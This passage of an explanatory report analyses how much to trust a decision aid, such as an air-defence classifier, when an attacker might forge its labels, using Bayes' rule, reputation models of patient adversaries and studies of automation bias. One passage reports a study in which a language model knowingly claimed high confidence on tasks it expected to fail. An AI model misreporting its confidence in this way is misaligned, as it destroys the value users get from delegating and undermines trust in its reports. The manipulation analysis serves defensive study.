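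A saboteur who wanted to recreate the first error on *Vincennes* would not need to corrupt Aegis. One false transponder reply at the right moment might be enough, because the crew relied so heavily on a reading that they saw only once or twice. Falsifying the altitude would be harder, because the ship's own radar was measuring it. But the radar's measurement helps only if somebody looks at it, and the one officer whose job was to advise the captain on air threats did not look.

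## How much should advice be discounted when manipulation is possible?

A warning is strong evidence of a threat when the aid gives it far more often for real threats than for harmless contacts. An attacker who can set off the warning weakens that evidence, because the aid then warns about harmless contacts too. Operators can calculate how much weaker the evidence becomes with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability after new evidence.

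### The formula and its cap

The rule is easiest to use with odds. If one aircraft in 4,001 is hostile, the odds of hostile to friendly are 1 to 4,000. The operator updates these odds by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the advice is if the threat is real than if it is not. Psychologists use the same calculation as a standard for judging how people respond to each other's advice. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) uses an adviser's reliability to calculate how much a participant's confidence should change when the adviser agrees or disagrees.

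For an aid that nobody has tampered with, the hit rate, h, is the share of hostile contacts that it labels "hostile", and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of friendly contacts that it labels "hostile". The likelihood ratio of a "hostile" label is h divided by f.

Now let m be the chance that an attacker forces the label "hostile" onto the contact in question, whatever that contact is. The attacker might want the crew to shoot down a friendly aircraft, waste missiles or lose faith in the aid. With probability m the label is certain to appear, and with probability 1 − m the aid works as usual. A hostile aircraft therefore draws the label with probability (1 − m)h + m, and a friendly one with probability (1 − m)f + m. Dividing the first by the second gives the discounted ratio:

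likelihood ratio of "hostile" = ((1 − m)h + m) / ((1 − m)f + m)

When m is 0, the ratio is h/f. When m is 1, it equals 1, so the label carries no information. In between, the numerator is at most 1 and the denominator is at least m, so the ratio is at most 1/m. If an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of forcing the label, a "hostile" label can multiply the odds by at most 100, however good the sensors are and however well the aid did in testing.

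The cap also covers repeated readings. Suppose a console labels the same aircraft "hostile" ten times in a row, and one attack could have forced all ten labels. A friendly aircraft would then produce that run with probability at least m, so the ten readings together can raise the odds that the aircraft is hostile by a factor of at most 1/m. An operator who counts each reading as fresh evidence will become nearly certain without justification. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) analyses a related mistake, in which a learner takes an expert's data at face value although the expert sometimes supplies misleading data. The learner calculates correctly from a false assumption about where the data came from.

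### A worked example

The figures below are illustrative except for the base rate, which is the 4,000-to-1 ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles in Iraq in 2003 (Defense Science Board, 2005). This ratio compares aircraft with missiles, so it only roughly approximates the odds that an unidentified contact is hostile. The board added that about 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times over 41,000 coalition flights, so even a very improbable failure could end in a shootdown.

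Take 4,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy, and an aid with a hit rate of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 0.001.

| Chance of a forced "hostile" label (m) | Likelihood ratio of "hostile" | Chance that a contact labelled "hostile" is hostile | Friendly aircraft labelled "hostile" for each enemy so labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 20% | 4 |
| 0.001 | 495 | 11% | 8 |
| 0.01 | 90 | 2.2% | 44 |
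| 0.1 | 9.8 | 0.24% | 407 |

Even with no attacker, four warnings in five are false. In the row for m = 0.01, the attacker forces the "hostile" label onto 4,000 of 400,000 friendly aircraft, and the aid mislabels another 396 by itself. Of 100 enemy aircraft, 99 get the label. Therefore, of about 4,495 aircraft labeled "hostile", 99 are enemies.

A 1 per cent chance of manipulation is ten times this aid's false-alarm rate, so forced labels far outnumber ordinary errors. As a rule of thumb, the likelihood ratio falls by about half when the chance of manipulation, m, equals the false-alarm rate, f. A more accurate aid therefore loses more of its value to the same small chance of attack. If engineers cut the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.0001, the ratio without an attacker rises from 990 to 9,900, but with m at 0.01 it rises only from 90 to 98. Once manipulation is a serious possibility, improving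 ordinary accuracy further adds very little, and the money would be better spent on making the attack harder.

Operators should not ignore a discounted warning, because even at m = 0.1 the label makes an enemy almost ten times more likely than before. Whether that is enough to act on depends heavily on the starting odds. If one contact in ten is hostile, as might be the case in the middle of a raid, the ratio of 90 gives a 91 per cent chance that the contact is an enemy, compared with 2.2 per cent in the example. The example's odds of 4,000 to 1 are an average over a month of war, and the odds at the time of most decisions will be different. A crew that suspects its aid therefore still has to consider how common threats are at that moment.

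### Which advice an attack spoils

The attacker in this example only ever forces the label "hostile", so a "friendly" label means the attacker has left that contact alone. The aid labels hostile aircraft "friendly" with probability (1 − m)(1 − h), and friendly aircraft "friendly" with probability (1 − m)(1 − f). The factor 1 − m cancels in the likelihood ratio, which is about 0.01 whatever m is. A "friendly" label therefore cuts the chance that the aircraft is hostile from one in 4,001 to about one in 400,000, the same as if manipulation were impossible.

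A crew that switches off the aid loses that evidence. It goes back to treating every contact as a one-in-4,001 risk and can no longer use the aid to pick out the few that deserve attention. If the crew fears only attacks that force alarms, it should doubt the alarms and keep believing the all-clears.

If the attacker wants to hide a threat, the "friendly" label becomes the suspect one, and the "hostile" label keeps its full ratio of 990. If m is now the chance of a forced "friendly" label, the ratio for "friendly" doubles from about 0.01 to 0.02 at m = 0.01. At m = 0.1 it is about 0.11, so the label lowers the odds of a threat by a factor of 9 instead of 100. The matching limit is that the ratio can never fall below m, so a "friendly" label that an attacker could have forced one time in ten can't lower the odds more than tenfold.

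This still understates the danger because it assumes the attacker picks contacts without regard to what they are. Someone hiding a raid would force the label "friendly" only onto the raiders. Suppose the attacker can do this for half of them. Only about one aircraft in 8,000 then gets a forged label, too few to notice in a log. But a hostile aircraft is now labeled "friendly" slightly more than half the time, so an all-clear is worth almost nothing, lowering the risk only from one in 4,001 to about one in 7,900. How far to trust an all-clear depends on how often an attacker could disguise an enemy, while trust in an alarm depends on how often an attacker could make a friendly aircraft look like an enemy. These two chances may be very different, and a single figure for the aid's trustworthiness will hide the difference.

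An operator who doesn't know what the attacker wants has to discount both labels, each by its own m. With a 1 per cent chance of forgery in each direction, spread evenly over contacts, a "hostile" label still multiplies the odds that a contact is hostile by about 90, and a "friendly" label divides them by about 50.

### What a second source adds

Suppose the operator at m = 0.01 can consult a second source, such as a different sensor, with a hit rate of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 0.0099. Its likelihood ratio is 100, so without interference it is much less accurate than the first source.

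If the attacker cannot influence the second source, the two likelihood ratios multiply. The first "hostile" label has a ratio of 90 and the second has a ratio of 100, for a combined ratio of about 9,000. The second label therefore raises the chance that the contact is hostile from 2.2 to 69 per cent. The check is just as useful if the second source reports "not hostile", because the risk then falls to about one in 4,400, close to its level before the first label.

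If an attacker controls both sources and makes them give the same label, their agreement raises the chance that the aircraft is hostile only from 2.2 to about 2.4 per cent. Agreement almost rules out chance error, since both sources would mislabel the same friendly aircraft only about once in 100,000 cases, but it does nothing to rule out the attack, which still produces two matching labels 1 per cent of the time. Two displays fed by the same compromised controller, as at Natanz, would look to an operator like strong confirmation.

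Most real pairs of sources lie between these extremes. Even two sensors of different makes may send their data through one network switch. A small overlap greatly weakens the evidence that agreement provides. Suppose an attacker who has taken over the first source has a 10 per cent chance of having taken over the second as well. Agreement then gives an 18 per cent chance that the contact is hostile, instead of 69 per cent. An operator who treats a mostly independent check as fully independent will badly overrate it.

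The example also assumes that errors not caused by an attack are unrelated. Bad weather or an unusual aircraft can cause errors in two working sensors at once, and then even an attack-proof second source is worth less than 100.

### When is acting worth it?

A probability doesn't settle whether to fire. That depends on what each mistake costs. Let C_false be the cost of firing at a harmless contact and C_miss the cost of letting a hostile one through. If p is the chance that the contact is hostile, firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false and holding fire has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Firing is the cheaper choice when

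p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The threshold is 50 per cent if the two mistakes are equally bad, and about 4.8 per cent if a miss is 20 times as bad as a wrongful shot.

In the worked example, where the aircraft has a 2.2 per cent chance of being hostile, firing is justified only if failing to stop an enemy is about 44 times as bad as hitting a friendly aircraft. With no attacker, a factor of 4 would be enough, and at m = 0.1 the factor rises to about 407. These factors match the last column of the table, which gives the number of friendly aircraft hit for each enemy stopped. Stopping one enemy has to be worth at least that many wrongful shots.

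Counting only lives gives a rough idea of when such factors apply. If every missed attacker sinks a ship and kills all 300 people aboard, a miss loses 150 times as many lives as shooting down a friendly jet with a crew of two. If only one missed attacker in ten does so, the factor is 15, which justifies firing with a sound aid but not at m = 0.01. If the contact might be an airliner carrying 300 people, the factor is at most 1, and no label in the table justifies firing. The same warning with the same discount can therefore justify different actions, depending on what else the contact might be.

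If a miss still counts as 20 times as bad as a wrongful shot, we can compare discounting too much with discounting too little over 10,000 aircraft, of which two or three are hostile. If nobody is attacking the aid but the crew ignores its warnings, the crew avoids about 10 wrongful shots but lets through about 2.5 enemies that it would have stopped, a net loss equivalent to 39 wrongful shots. If an attacker is forcing 1 per cent of labels and the crew believes all of them, it fires on about 110 friendly aircraft to stop the same 2.5 enemies, a net loss equivalent to about 60 wrongful shots. If misses were weighted heavily enough, needless suspicion would be the worse error.

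In practice, operators can often check before deciding whether to fire. With the harms weighted as before, an operator who sees a 2.2 per cent chance of a real attacker and cannot check should hold fire, with an expected harm equivalent to 0.44 wrongful shots. Consulting the independent second source, and firing only if it confirms, reduces that to about 0.014. If the attacker controls both sources, the check does not help, because even a confirmation raises the chance only to 2.4 per cent and the operator would still hold fire. The calculation leaves out the time a check takes, so an operator who would otherwise fire at once has to weigh the gain from checking against the chance that a real attacker gets through during the delay.

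### An attacker who waits

So far m has been a fixed number, as if the attacker decided at random whether to act on each contact, but attackers choose when to act. Economists have studied this problem since Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a decision-maker who must repeatedly decide whether to trust an informant whose motives are uncertain. The informant is either a friend, who wants what the decision-maker wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The decision-maker can judge which only by whether the informant's past information turned out to be right.

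An enemy who lies at once gains a little but loses all credibility, and so won't be believed later, when more may be at stake. The enemy therefore has a reason to behave exactly like a friend until a lie is worth more than the credibility it destroys. Morris (1997), who extended the model, describes the bad adviser as sometimes telling the truth to invest in a reputation and sometimes lying to exploit it. In his version, the importance of each decision varies at random from one period to the next.

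*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) uses a small example to show how a candidate with bad intentions can build a good track record. A board fills a post five times, each time choosing between a dependable candidate, worth half a point, and an abler one, worth a full point when behaving well and nothing when behaving badly. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the abler candidate has good intentions. If there were only one appointment, it would choose the dependable candidate. With five, there is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, in which the board picks the abler candidate for the first four terms. A candidate with bad intentions behaves perfectly for three terms, has an even chance of behaving well in the fourth, and misbehaves in the fifth.

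A long record of good conduct is no evidence of good faith if a patient adversary would have produced the same record. After three terms of perfect conduct, the board still puts the chance of good intentions at one in three, because good and bad candidates behave identically in those terms and the likelihood ratio of good conduct is exactly 1. Only the fourth term is informative, and good conduct then raises the chance to one half.

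An attacker with a hidden way into an aid is in a better position than Sobel's enemy, who has to build credibility by giving the other side accurate and helpful information. The attacker doesn't have to do this, because the aid's well-meaning developers make it accurate. But an attacker who waits risks discovery. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each month that someone finds and closes the way in, and that the attacker can use it only once. If a target in six months' time is worth ten times today's, waiting is worth 0.9 to the power of 6, times 10, or about 5.3 times as much as striking now. If the later target is worth only 1.5 times today's, the attacker should strike now. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod (1979) studied this trade-off for double agents, cracked codes and other means of surprise that may be exposed when used. Axelrod also warned that leaders may be overconfident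 about predicting their opponents just when the stakes get large.

An operator can take h and f from the aid's record, with the usual caution about unfamiliar conditions, but not m, because an attacker can choose when to force false labels. Suppose an aid assesses 10,000 contacts a year, 100 of them during a single raid, and an attacker can force ten false labels. Averaged over the year, m is 0.001. If the attacker saves all ten for the raid, m is 0.1 during the raid and zero otherwise. If one contact in ten is hostile during the raid, an operator using the yearly average would calculate that a "hostile" label is right 98 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 52 per cent. The operator has to estimate m from other evidence, such as who has had access to the aid, whether anyone has changed its software or data, and what an enemy would gain from a false label now.

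Organisations often try out a new aid on minor decisions and give it bigger ones as it proves itself. This is a sensible way to guard against faults, which show up in minor decisions too, but it works badly against a patient attacker, who has more reason to wait each time the stakes rise. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) describes a similar incentive in a model where the person receiving the advice has hidden motives. That person may act against their own immediate interest while stakes are small, because larger ones lie ahead. In the model, this good behaviour benefits both sides while it lasts. The same is true of an aid whose attacker is waiting, because its advice is good in the meantime and the operator is right to use it.

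Sobel's model isn't enough reason to treat a good record as a bad sign. Many attackers don't have time to build one first, because their access is brief, an update may lock them out, or they want immediate results. The models also assume very careful reasoning on both sides, and Salonen and Wiberg note that their model has equilibria other than the one they describe.

### What a mistake reveals

In the simplest models, a lie exposes the enemy. Real aids also make honest errors, so an attacker's lies can pass for mistakes. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to informants whose own information is imperfect. They found that these informants can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out, because each false statement might have been an honest error.

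The terms in the formula also show how far honest errors can hide an attack. If a contact labelled "hostile" turns out to be friendly, the chance that an attacker forced the label is m / (m + (1 − m)f). At m = 0.01 and a false-alarm rate of 0.001, that chance is 91 per cent. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05, it is 17 per cent, and a crew would reasonably blame the equipment. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) builds this kind of inference into a model of a traveller crossing a network that an opponent may have sabotaged. The traveller compares what she finds at each stop with what she expected. A large discrepancy raises her belief that the opponent has interfered, and also affects her belief about whether the opponent acts strategically or at random. Manipulation takes more value away from an accurate aid than from an inaccurate one, but each wrong answer from the accurate aid is much stronger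 evidence of an attack.

Operators can't learn from mistakes they don't find out about. In *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), a user must hand an AI agent a task to see whether it would have succeeded. An operator who stops following an aid's advice may likewise stop learning whether the advice was right.

In their game, the adviser itself has a motive to mislead, and there is no outside attacker. The adviser is an agent that earns a fee for each task it receives and reports how confident it is. Honest reporting is never an equilibrium, because a user who believed that every agent was honest would put any failure down to bad luck, and an agent could exaggerate safely. The researchers also gave a language model the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks that it knew it would probably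 fail. They calculated that this destroyed 68 per cent of what users could have gained from delegating, and that 71 per cent of the loss came from information missing from the reports. No discount could recover that part, and the cap of 1/m has the same consequence. Correct discounting stops an operator from being misled, but it can't restore the information that manipulation removed from the advice.

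Automatic trust scores have a related weakness. If software rates an aid by its recent accuracy, an attacker who knows the rule can plan around it. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) analyzes a similar problem, in which credibility is a public score that rises and falls by a mechanical rule and a sender must decide how best to manage it.

### What if nobody knows m?

The obvious objection is that operators can't know m. Tests can measure a false-alarm rate, but a particular aid may never have had a confirmed attack from which to estimate m, and an attacker can change m in response to what the defenders believe. Someone who picks a figure anyway may get a precise answer that no evidence supports. In the worked example, raising m from 0.001 to 0.1 lowers the chance of a hostile contact from 11 per cent to 0.24 per cent, and few people could say with confidence which end of that range applies.

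The objection is serious, but leaving m out doesn't avoid it. An operator who takes the label at face value is using m = 0, which is also a guess and usually a worse one. Zero is a particularly bad choice because no amount of evidence can change it. The psychologists' model of advice-taking would have the same problem with participants who report complete certainty, so it keeps every confidence rating slightly away from 0 and 1 to let advice have an effect.

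For a single warning, an operator can use the average value of m, because both halves of the formula change in proportion to m. For example, a 10 per cent chance of an attack that forges one label in ten has the same effect as a certain attack that forges one in a hundred, since both give m = 0.01 and a ratio of 90. The average is not enough for a series of warnings, because one attack may be behind all of them and the early ones are evidence about whether it is under way.

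To decide, the operator needs to know only whether m is above or below the level at which the better choice switches from firing to holding fire. In the worked example, those levels are as follows.

| How many times worse a miss is than a wrongful shot | Fire on the label alone only if m is below |
|---|---|
| 3 | Never |
| 10 | 0.15% |
| 44 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 25% |

At a factor of 3, the operator should hold fire even if the aid is sound, so the value of m doesn't affect the decision. At 1,000, only a very high chance of forgery would change the decision. Uncertainty about m matters in the middle rows, where people can at least argue about a definite question, such as whether an enemy could be forging more than one label in 700.

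Monitoring and audits can narrow the range. *A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks* (2018) uses counts of how often monitoring finds a component compromised, intact or undecided to update a probability for each. If auditors check 300 randomly chosen labels against the raw data and find no forgery, they can be about 95 per cent confident that m was below 1 per cent over that period. Showing with the same confidence that m was below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 clean checks. These bounds apply only to forgeries the auditors could have recognised and only to the period they sampled.

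When there are too few recorded attacks to estimate how often they happen, defenders can list the attacks they think possible and weight them. *Statistical Decision Making for Authentication and Intrusion Detection* (2009) does this for intruders on a computer system. It averages over possible attackers according to prior belief, and derives an upper bound on how probable the observed data would be if an attacker had produced them. The bound is useful to someone who would rather overestimate the probability of an attack than underestimate it. The bound is still subjective, though, and an attack that nobody thought of gets no weight.

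A stricter approach is to act only if the action looks acceptable under every plausible assumption. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) gives a version with a guarantee for AI systems. The method keeps a small set of the theories that best fit the data and checks whether all of them put the chance of harm below a threshold. If they do, the true chance is very unlikely to exceed the threshold, provided the correct theory was on the original list with enough weight. In the worked example, with m anywhere from 0 to 0.1, a firing rule of this kind would use the 0.24 per cent figure and almost always hold fire.

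But "worst case" is ambiguous when both choices can kill people. Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad as a wrongful shot. Assuming the worst about the aid means setting m to 0.1, and the operator should then hold fire. An operator who wants to limit the worst expected loss should instead fire. The expected loss from firing is at most about 1 wrongful shot, when the label is almost certainly false. The expected loss from holding can be equivalent to 4 wrongful shots, when the aid is sound and the chance of a real enemy is 20 per cent. With m at 0.01, ordinary averaging favours holding. Anyone who proposes a worst-case rule has to say which worst case they mean and set a limit on m. If m can be as high as 1, the label might be worthless, so assuming the worst about the aid means always rejecting it, and an attacker could disable a sound aid by starting a rumour.

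Operators can't do this arithmetic in the seconds before a missile launch, which is a reason for commanders to do it beforehand. Commanders can decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other, what level of m would change the answer, and which reports they would treat as showing that m has reached that level. The operator then only needs to know which rule is in force. But an attacker who learns a fixed rule can stay just below the level that triggers extra caution, or deliberately push a crew over it.

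The best protection against a wrong guess about m is an independent check. If a miss is treated as 10 times as bad as a wrongful shot, the label alone justifies firing only when m is below 0.15 per cent. If the second source from the earlier example confirms the label, and the attacker can't manipulate that source, firing is justified for any m up to about 25 per cent. With that confirmation, a crew would make the same decision whether forgery affects one label in a thousand or one in ten. But if an attacker who controls the first source has a 10 per cent chance of also controlling the second, the limit drops to about 2 per cent, and those two forgery rates again lead to different decisions.

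## How do people adjust their trust when an aid makes ordinary errors?

Operators mostly adjust their trust by watching when an aid is right or wrong, rather than by calculating likelihood ratios. Psychologists have studied this for decades using aids that make ordinary errors, with no attacker involved. People in these studies follow some bad advice and reject some good advice, and the results give a baseline for judging how operators behave when someone manipulates an aid.

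### Trust from one trial to the next

Most experiments measure trust with a questionnaire at the end, which can't show how that trust developed. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, asked 75 adults to rate their trust in an aid from 0 to 100 after each of 40 trials. Participants first looked at 150 pictures. In each trial, they saw two pictures, chose the one they remembered, received the aid's recommendation and gave a final answer. They learned whether that answer was right before rating their trust. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it made mistakes but not how many.

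| First answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Yang and colleagues found that a wrong recommendation lowered trust roughly two to four times as much as a right one raised it. Earlier experiments had found the same imbalance when an aid failed only once or twice in a long series. In Yang and colleagues' work, it persisted when up to 30 per cent of the recommendations were wrong.

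This pattern, which researchers call a negativity bias, isn't necessarily a mistake. If someone uses Bayes' rule to estimate an aid's success rate and currently puts it at 80 per cent, a failure will lower that estimate four times as much as a success would raise it, because the person already expected a success. An imbalance of the size in the table is therefore compatible with sensible learning.

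The effect of the final outcome on trust is harder to justify. When participants had first answered correctly and the aid then gave wrong advice, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched to the aid's answer and by 3.7 if they kept their own. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. Participants may also have switched on trials when they trusted the aid more, and so had more trust to lose. Either way, trust fell less after an error that did no harm, although the error was equally strong evidence that the aid was unreliable. A crew that catches a false label in time may similarly learn too little from it.

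After 40 trials, which took about nine minutes, average trust was 57 with the 70 per cent aid, 74 with the 80 per cent aid and 82 with the 90 per cent aid. So people ranked the aids correctly without knowing their error rates, but they had immediate feedback on every decision, which air-defence crews usually lack.

People also differ widely around these averages. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, had 130 people use a joystick to keep a moving circle on target while also checking drone photographs for a human figure. An automated detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" at the start of each of 100 trials and was right 62 to 70 per cent of the time. Participants could see only one task at a time, so checking the photographs left less time for tracking.

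The researchers fitted a simple model to each person's trust ratings. It keeps one running total for the detector's successes and another for its failures, and predicts trust from the share that successes make up. Each person can give successes and failures different weights. They then sorted people by their average trust and by how closely their ratings followed the model:

- 91 were "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust was fairly high and changed smoothly as the model predicted.
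- 25 were "disbelievers", whose trust stayed very low. On average, the model gave their failures about 15 times the weight of their successes.
- 14 were "oscillators", whose trust swung widely in ways the model could not follow.

The disbelievers accepted the detector's output without checking it on 18 per cent of trials, compared with 42 per cent for the Bayesian group. Despite the extra checking, their detection scores were not significantly better, and their tracking was clearly worse, so their total score was about 11 per cent lower. But players in this game lost at most 5 points for missing a threat and could earn up to 10 for good tracking. If a missed threat could sink a ship, checking more often, as the disbelievers did, might be better.

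Disbelievers tended to be more neurotic and to expect less of automation in general. Chung and Yang used seven such traits to predict each person's group and were right 70 per cent of the time. Calling everyone Bayesian would have been about as accurate, since 70 per cent of the participants were in that group. The method did identify some of the people outside it, but it's too weak a basis for selecting operators.

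"Bayesian" here means only that a person's trust changes systematically with the aid's record. The model does not include any belief that someone might be interfering with the aid.

### Alarms and silence

A single trust rating combines an operator's trust in an aid's alarms with trust in the absence of alarms, though the operator can treat the two separately. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is holding back as long as there is no alarm. Reliance usually has a broader meaning that covers acting on any of the aid's advice.

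Ideally, people's readiness to act on an alarm would depend only on how often alarms are real, and their reliance on silence only on how often silence is right. False alarms would then reduce only compliance, and misses would reduce only reliance on silence. A crew that feared only forged alarms would need this separation to doubt alarms while still relying on silence.

People don't fully separate compliance with an aid's alarms from reliance on its silence. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students did a tracking task while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to report failures, when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid caught every failure but also gave an alarm in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure.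 A fourth group's aid never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were therefore right 60 per cent of the time, and the researchers told participants in advance which kind of error to expect.

As expected, students whose aid missed failures watched the gauge themselves and overlooked only 5 per cent of the failures the aid missed. They always responded when the alarm sounded.

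False alarms hurt performance more. Students whose aid gave false alarms were worse at telling real failures from normal readings than students with no aid, and they accepted 35 per cent of the false alarms. They also tracked worse than the group with the perfect aid, even in trials without an alarm. Their aid never missed a failure, so they had no need to watch the gauge when no alarm sounded. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms reduce both compliance with alarms and reliance on silence.

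Tracking may also have been worse because this aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials. Students could expect to have to check the gauge within seconds, so they might sensibly have begun reading it early. Each group also had only seven or eight people. In some other experiments, each type of error mainly affected a different response, while in others both types affected both responses.

If false alarms do make people trust an aid less when it is silent, forged alarms could also keep a crew from relying on all-clears that the attacker had not altered.

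### Can an aid be worse than none?

The two imperfect aids in the gauge experiment were, on average, worse than no aid. This agrees with a widely cited estimate by Wickens and Dixon (2007), who combined the results of earlier experiments. They found that aids tend to improve performance when they are right more than about 70 per cent of the time and can harm it when they are right less often. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* puts the threshold slightly higher, at around 75 per cent, and adds that people may keep depending on a less accurate aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

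Bad advice can be worse than no advice because people follow some of its errors and spend attention checking the rest. An operator who simply disregarded a poor aid would lose nothing by having it.

The 70 per cent figure isn't a safe standard for choosing an aid, because the share of correct advice depends on how common threats are. In Chung and Yang's experiment, the detector always caught 80 per cent of threats and gave a false alarm on 40 per cent of harmless trials, yet it had five levels of reliability because the number of threats changed.

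| Threats in 100 trials | Advice that was right | "Danger" alerts that were right | "Clear" signals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 8 of 44 (18%) | 54 of 56 (96%) |
| 50 | 70% | 40 of 60 (67%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |

With 90 threats in 100 trials, the same detector would be right 78 per cent of the time, comfortably above the 70 per cent threshold. If only 10 trials in 100 contained a threat, a useless aid that always reported "Clear" would be right 90 per cent of the time. In air defence, where nearly every contact is harmless, any aid worth installing will be right far more than 70 per cent of the time.

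The threshold also depends on how well people do without help. The students in the gauge experiment were good at spotting failures unaided, so a poor aid could help them little. Someone who can't read the raw data at all might benefit from an aid that is right 65 per cent of the time. The estimate is best taken as a warning that a weak aid can do harm even when its users know it is weak.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

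Automation bias means following an aid more than its reliability justifies, and algorithm aversion means rejecting one that would have helped. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both in a military task with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants saw a partly hidden aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and used its wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was right and varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

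People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. How readily they followed the AI depended on how much they already knew about AI and had used it. Holding other factors constant, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background changed their answer 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. They attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about a subject. The estimate for people with the most background is the least certain, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants could answer both of the survey's factual questions about AI.

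This curve measures willingness to follow advice, not bias, because it also counts changes to a correct answer. Participants got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 50, and someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser. Those who did well in practice were harder to sway. People who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

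In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who may one day do it in their jobs. They tested the cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. They looked only at the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. They estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 per cent.

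Cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice answers right against the public's 52 per cent. The estimated gap remains after adjusting for this difference in accuracy, but the two surveys took place three years apart and the cadets differed from the public in many other ways. West Point's training could plausibly explain the gap, but the experiment can't show that it does.

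Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make undue rejection far more common than undue acceptance. This figure is doubtful because it seems to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and so had nothing to reject. They describe counting rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the cadets had five easy rounds each and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of all rounds, which makes roughly 520 easy rounds with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516. The figures for following wrong advice don't have this problem, because they count only people who changed their answer.

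Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, while the comparison group hardly responded to the description. The advice was just as likely to be wrong under either description. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of better calibration, which it would be in ordinary life, since testing is a good reason for trust. But if someone tampers with an aid after its tests, operators who respond to its record of testing will still give it the extra trust.

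The best-known evidence that people reject aids that err comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Participants chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, with money depending on accuracy. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human.

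People can underuse a good aid even when it has not failed strikingly. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants made yes-or-no judgements with an aid that also stated how certain it was. With a neutral threshold, the aid alone would have been right about 93 per cent of the time. People combined its advice with their own judgement so poorly that they performed close to the least efficient strategies the researchers modelled. Pairs of people made much better use of each other's judgements.

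Whether people overtrust an aid or reject it seems to depend largely on whether they notice its errors. Participants in the forecasting experiments saw the right answer after each forecast, so every mistake was obvious. Automation bias is more likely when errors are hard to see and the operator has other work to do. Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms gives radiologists no particular reason to look again at unmarked areas, and several studies found that radiologists using it became worse at detecting the cancers it failed to mark.

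A good record also encourages overtrust. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues also point out that AI errors now tend to be plausible but false outputs rather than obvious breakdowns, which should push people towards overtrust. The practice scores in the nine-country experiment suggest that an operator's self-confidence makes overtrust less likely.

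The same operator can trust an aid too much and later trust it too little. A crew may stop checking labels after a run of correct ones, then reject sound labels after one conspicuous failure. In the Patriot shootdowns, trust in the system's classifications was likewise followed by a ban on firing without permission.

### Does one faulty unit lower trust in the others?

Operators often use several aids at once, and may lower their trust in all of them when one fails. Researchers call this the pull-down effect. Keller and Rice, in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 participants watch two gauges during a simulated drone flight, each with its own aid. Although one aid was more reliable than the other, the participants did not judge them separately.

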